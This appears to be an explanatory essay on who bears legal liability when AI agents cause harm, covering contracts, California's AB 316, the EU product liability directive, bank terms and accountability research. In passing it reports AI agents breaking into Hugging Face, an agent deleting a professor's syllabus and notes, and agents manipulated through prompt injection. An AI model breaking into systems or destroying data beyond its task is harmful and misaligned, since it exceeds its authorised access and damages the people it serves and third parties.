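Discipline is what an organization does to its own members, such as retraining or dismissing them, and it doesn't always match their responsibility for the harm. The Air Force disciplined four members of the Arghandab crew while holding that their mistakes hadn't directly caused the deaths. Fair discipline also depends on having decided beforehand who was responsible for the risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from a European Commission department, describes four jobs that developers of general-purpose AI must assign under the code: owning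 risks, overseeing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The clinic's owner has no employer, so any discipline would have to come from outside, perhaps from a medical licensing board.

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to defective products, the maker can owe compensation even if it wasn't careless. The patient in the hospital may therefore have a claim even if nobody was at fault.

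### Must a user honor an agent's deals?

Suppose the agent had hired an emergency technician for $900 while the owner slept. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The drafters' commentary starts from the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. So the owner would probably have to pay the technician.

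The owner's liability is less clear if the owner had told the agent to spend nothing. Under the rule of apparent authority, an employer may still have to pay when a human employee overspends, if the employer's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the employee had authority. An owner who gave the agent the clinic's purchasing account could face the same argument. But software may not legally count as an agent, so a court would have to extend the rule or treat the software as the owner's tool.

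A business can also be liable to its customers for what its software tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, an airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after traveling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The case offers only limited guidance on what a court would do about a deleted database, because the chatbot only answered questions and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

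The prominent lawsuits of late 2026 concern people who never used the agent. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a public interest law group sued the company, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation and argues that internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI and four of its competitors in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

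The defendants in these suits can hardly argue that Hugging Face accepted the risk. A defendant is much more likely to argue this when an agent harms its own user. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes one such accident, in which an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

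### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316 and in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." All three of the clinic agent's principals fit that description, so none of them can use that defense if the patient sues them in California.

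The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted." It removes one excuse without creating a new right to compensation, so the patient would still need grounds to sue, such as carelessness. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

A recorded risk acceptance can help either side in such an argument. The agent's message shows that the owner weighed the danger, took precautions and consulted a doctor, which is good evidence of reasonable care. It also proves that the owner could foresee scrambled records, because the agent warned about them. Keeping no record would mainly deprive the owner of the evidence of care, since the database's maker had published the same warning.

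### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market on or after that date, so an agent that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules.

A company that puts its name on a product counts as the manufacturer, so the clinic's software company could be liable for an agent built on another company's model. The model's developer could also be liable if the model was the defective part. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can generally claim the full amount from any of them.

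The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| What a defective agent does | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Causes a missed dose check that injures a patient | Yes | It is a personal injury |
| Destroys the holiday photographs on a home computer | Yes | The data have no professional use |
| Scrambles the clinic's appointment book | No | The data are for professional use |
| Deletes a professor's lecture notes | Probably not | They are presumably professional data |
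| Sends a user's savings to the wrong account | No | The loss is purely financial |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction between injury and lost money. The directive therefore does not cover the losses that many people who approve agents' actions at work are most likely to suffer, so these people have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

The patient has a much stronger claim. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, and the owner is a third party to the patient's claim. The owner's approval of the fix therefore wouldn't reduce what the software company owes the patient. The company might owe less if the patient had ignored two calls about the missed check, because an injured person's own fault can reduce the claim.

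The patient would still have to prove that a product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The software company could reply that its agent made a backup, gave a clear warning and asked permission, and that the harm came from the database maker's faulty fix. A court can order companies to disclose evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the patient shows that it is likely, though the company can try to rebut that presumption.

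The directive also limits a manufacturer's usual defense that the defect appeared only after the product went on sale. The defense is unavailable if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So the database's maker couldn't use this defense whether the patient's injury came from the fix or from the flaw it was meant to correct.

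Until a country passes a law implementing a directive, an injured person generally can't use the directive to sue a private company. Austria's government had sent no bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

A separate EU proposal would have made it easier to win claims that depend on showing fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation to fill the gap. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament is split on the question.

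### Does clicking "approve" mean assuming the risk?

Under the legal doctrine of assumption of risk, people who knowingly and freely take on a danger may lose some or all of their claim against whoever created it. California's general rule on carelessness includes a related exception. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, people are responsible for injuries they carelessly cause, except to the extent that the injured person "brought the injury upon themselves."

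If a prompt shows only a command, a click to approve it is weak evidence that the user knew about the danger. The agent's message to the clinic's owner stated the danger, so if the owner read it and then approved the fix, they could hardly complain that it was risky.

The owner could still bring a claim over a mistake the approval didn't cover, such as backing up the wrong database. Suppose that mistake costs the clinic $200,000, and a California court finds the owner 30 percent at fault for approving without reading the message. The owner would recover $140,000, because California courts usually reduce compensation by the injured party's share of the fault.

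The patient never agreed to the risk, so the owner's approval can at most shift part of the liability for the patient's harm from the software company to the owner.

Companies can ask users to sign away their claims in advance, but courts don't enforce every waiver. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court invalidated a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before treatment, because patients need hospital care, can't bargain over the terms, and are under the hospital's control once admitted. A clinic that asked patients to waive all claims over its AI agent would probably face the same objections. California courts also generally refuse to enforce waivers of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, even for optional activities such as sports. The EU directive is stricter within its scope, since no contract can limit a manufacturer's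 liability to the injured person.

### Banks put the loss on the customer

American banks have been rewriting their terms to cover customers who give AI agents their passwords. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced that, starting November 24, 2026, requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." Customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the service.

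According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the agreement also states that the bank doesn't monitor what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them through prompt injection. Customers who withdraw an agent's access must keep proof, and they remain responsible for its actions until they notify the bank. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports similar warnings from those three banks.

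Other laws may override these terms. Federal rules can limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, and consumers can't waive that protection by contract. But if a customer gives a bank card to a relative who takes more than they agreed, the customer is usually liable for everything the relative takes before the customer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Regulators wrote that rule for people, and it's uncertain how it applies to software. If an agent wrongly sends $3,000, the customer could lose $50 or all of it, depending on whether the transfer counts as unauthorized. Business accounts, presumably including the clinic's, don't have the $50 limit.

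The banks have a reasonable argument, since the customer chose the agent and can restrict it. Unnamed sources in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) also say that many banks can't tell whether a customer actually directed an agent's activity. But customers can't easily detect prompt injection either, and no one can learn from the phrase "at your own risk" how large the risk is. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators are looking into whether banks are treating customers unfairly.

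A bank can also reduce the danger itself. JPMorgan blocks outside agents from customers' accounts. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Germany's Scalable Capital lets AI assistants prepare trades, but the customer has to approve each one, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Its customers still bear some risk from a bad trade, but they see the trade before it happens.

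### Does accountability make approvers more careful?

Some evidence suggests that holding people accountable can make them check automation more carefully. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. People who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy were less likely to miss problems the aid had missed, or to follow the aid when other instruments showed it was wrong. This is close to what an approver does, though it was a laboratory simulation.

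Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of research on accountability that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and when the audience cares more about how they decided than about the outcome. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say that instead of thinking carefully. An officer may therefore approve too many risks if the boss hates downtime, or refuse too many if the boss hates bad publicity.

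Doctors' fear of lawsuits shows how accountability can backfire. In 2005 David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Of these doctors, 93 percent said they practiced defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests or sending patients to other specialists. About 42 percent had restricted their work in the previous three years, sometimes by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. The doctors were describing their own behavior during a malpractice insurance crisis, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, they reported both refusing too much and passing decisions on, as critics of personal accountability predict.

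An independent officer has to face enough blame for delay to keep from refusing too often. In the clinic's case, the expected loss is $800 from the fix and $5,000 from waiting, so approving is the better choice for the officer only if each dollar of harm from waiting brings at least 16 percent as much blame as a dollar of harm from the fix ($800 ÷ $5,000). If the fix's expected loss were $4,000, the figure would be 80 percent. An organization therefore has to treat the two kinds of mistake more evenly when their expected losses are closer.

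These studies don't measure how accountability affects people who approve AI agents' actions. If Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions hold for them too, the clinic should review the owner's decisions by asking what the owner read, whom they consulted and which alternatives they considered. It should review some refusals and some approvals that turned out well, because people who are reviewed only after a disaster learn to avoid giving approval. The clinic should also record each decision that is passed on, including how long the patients waited for an answer.
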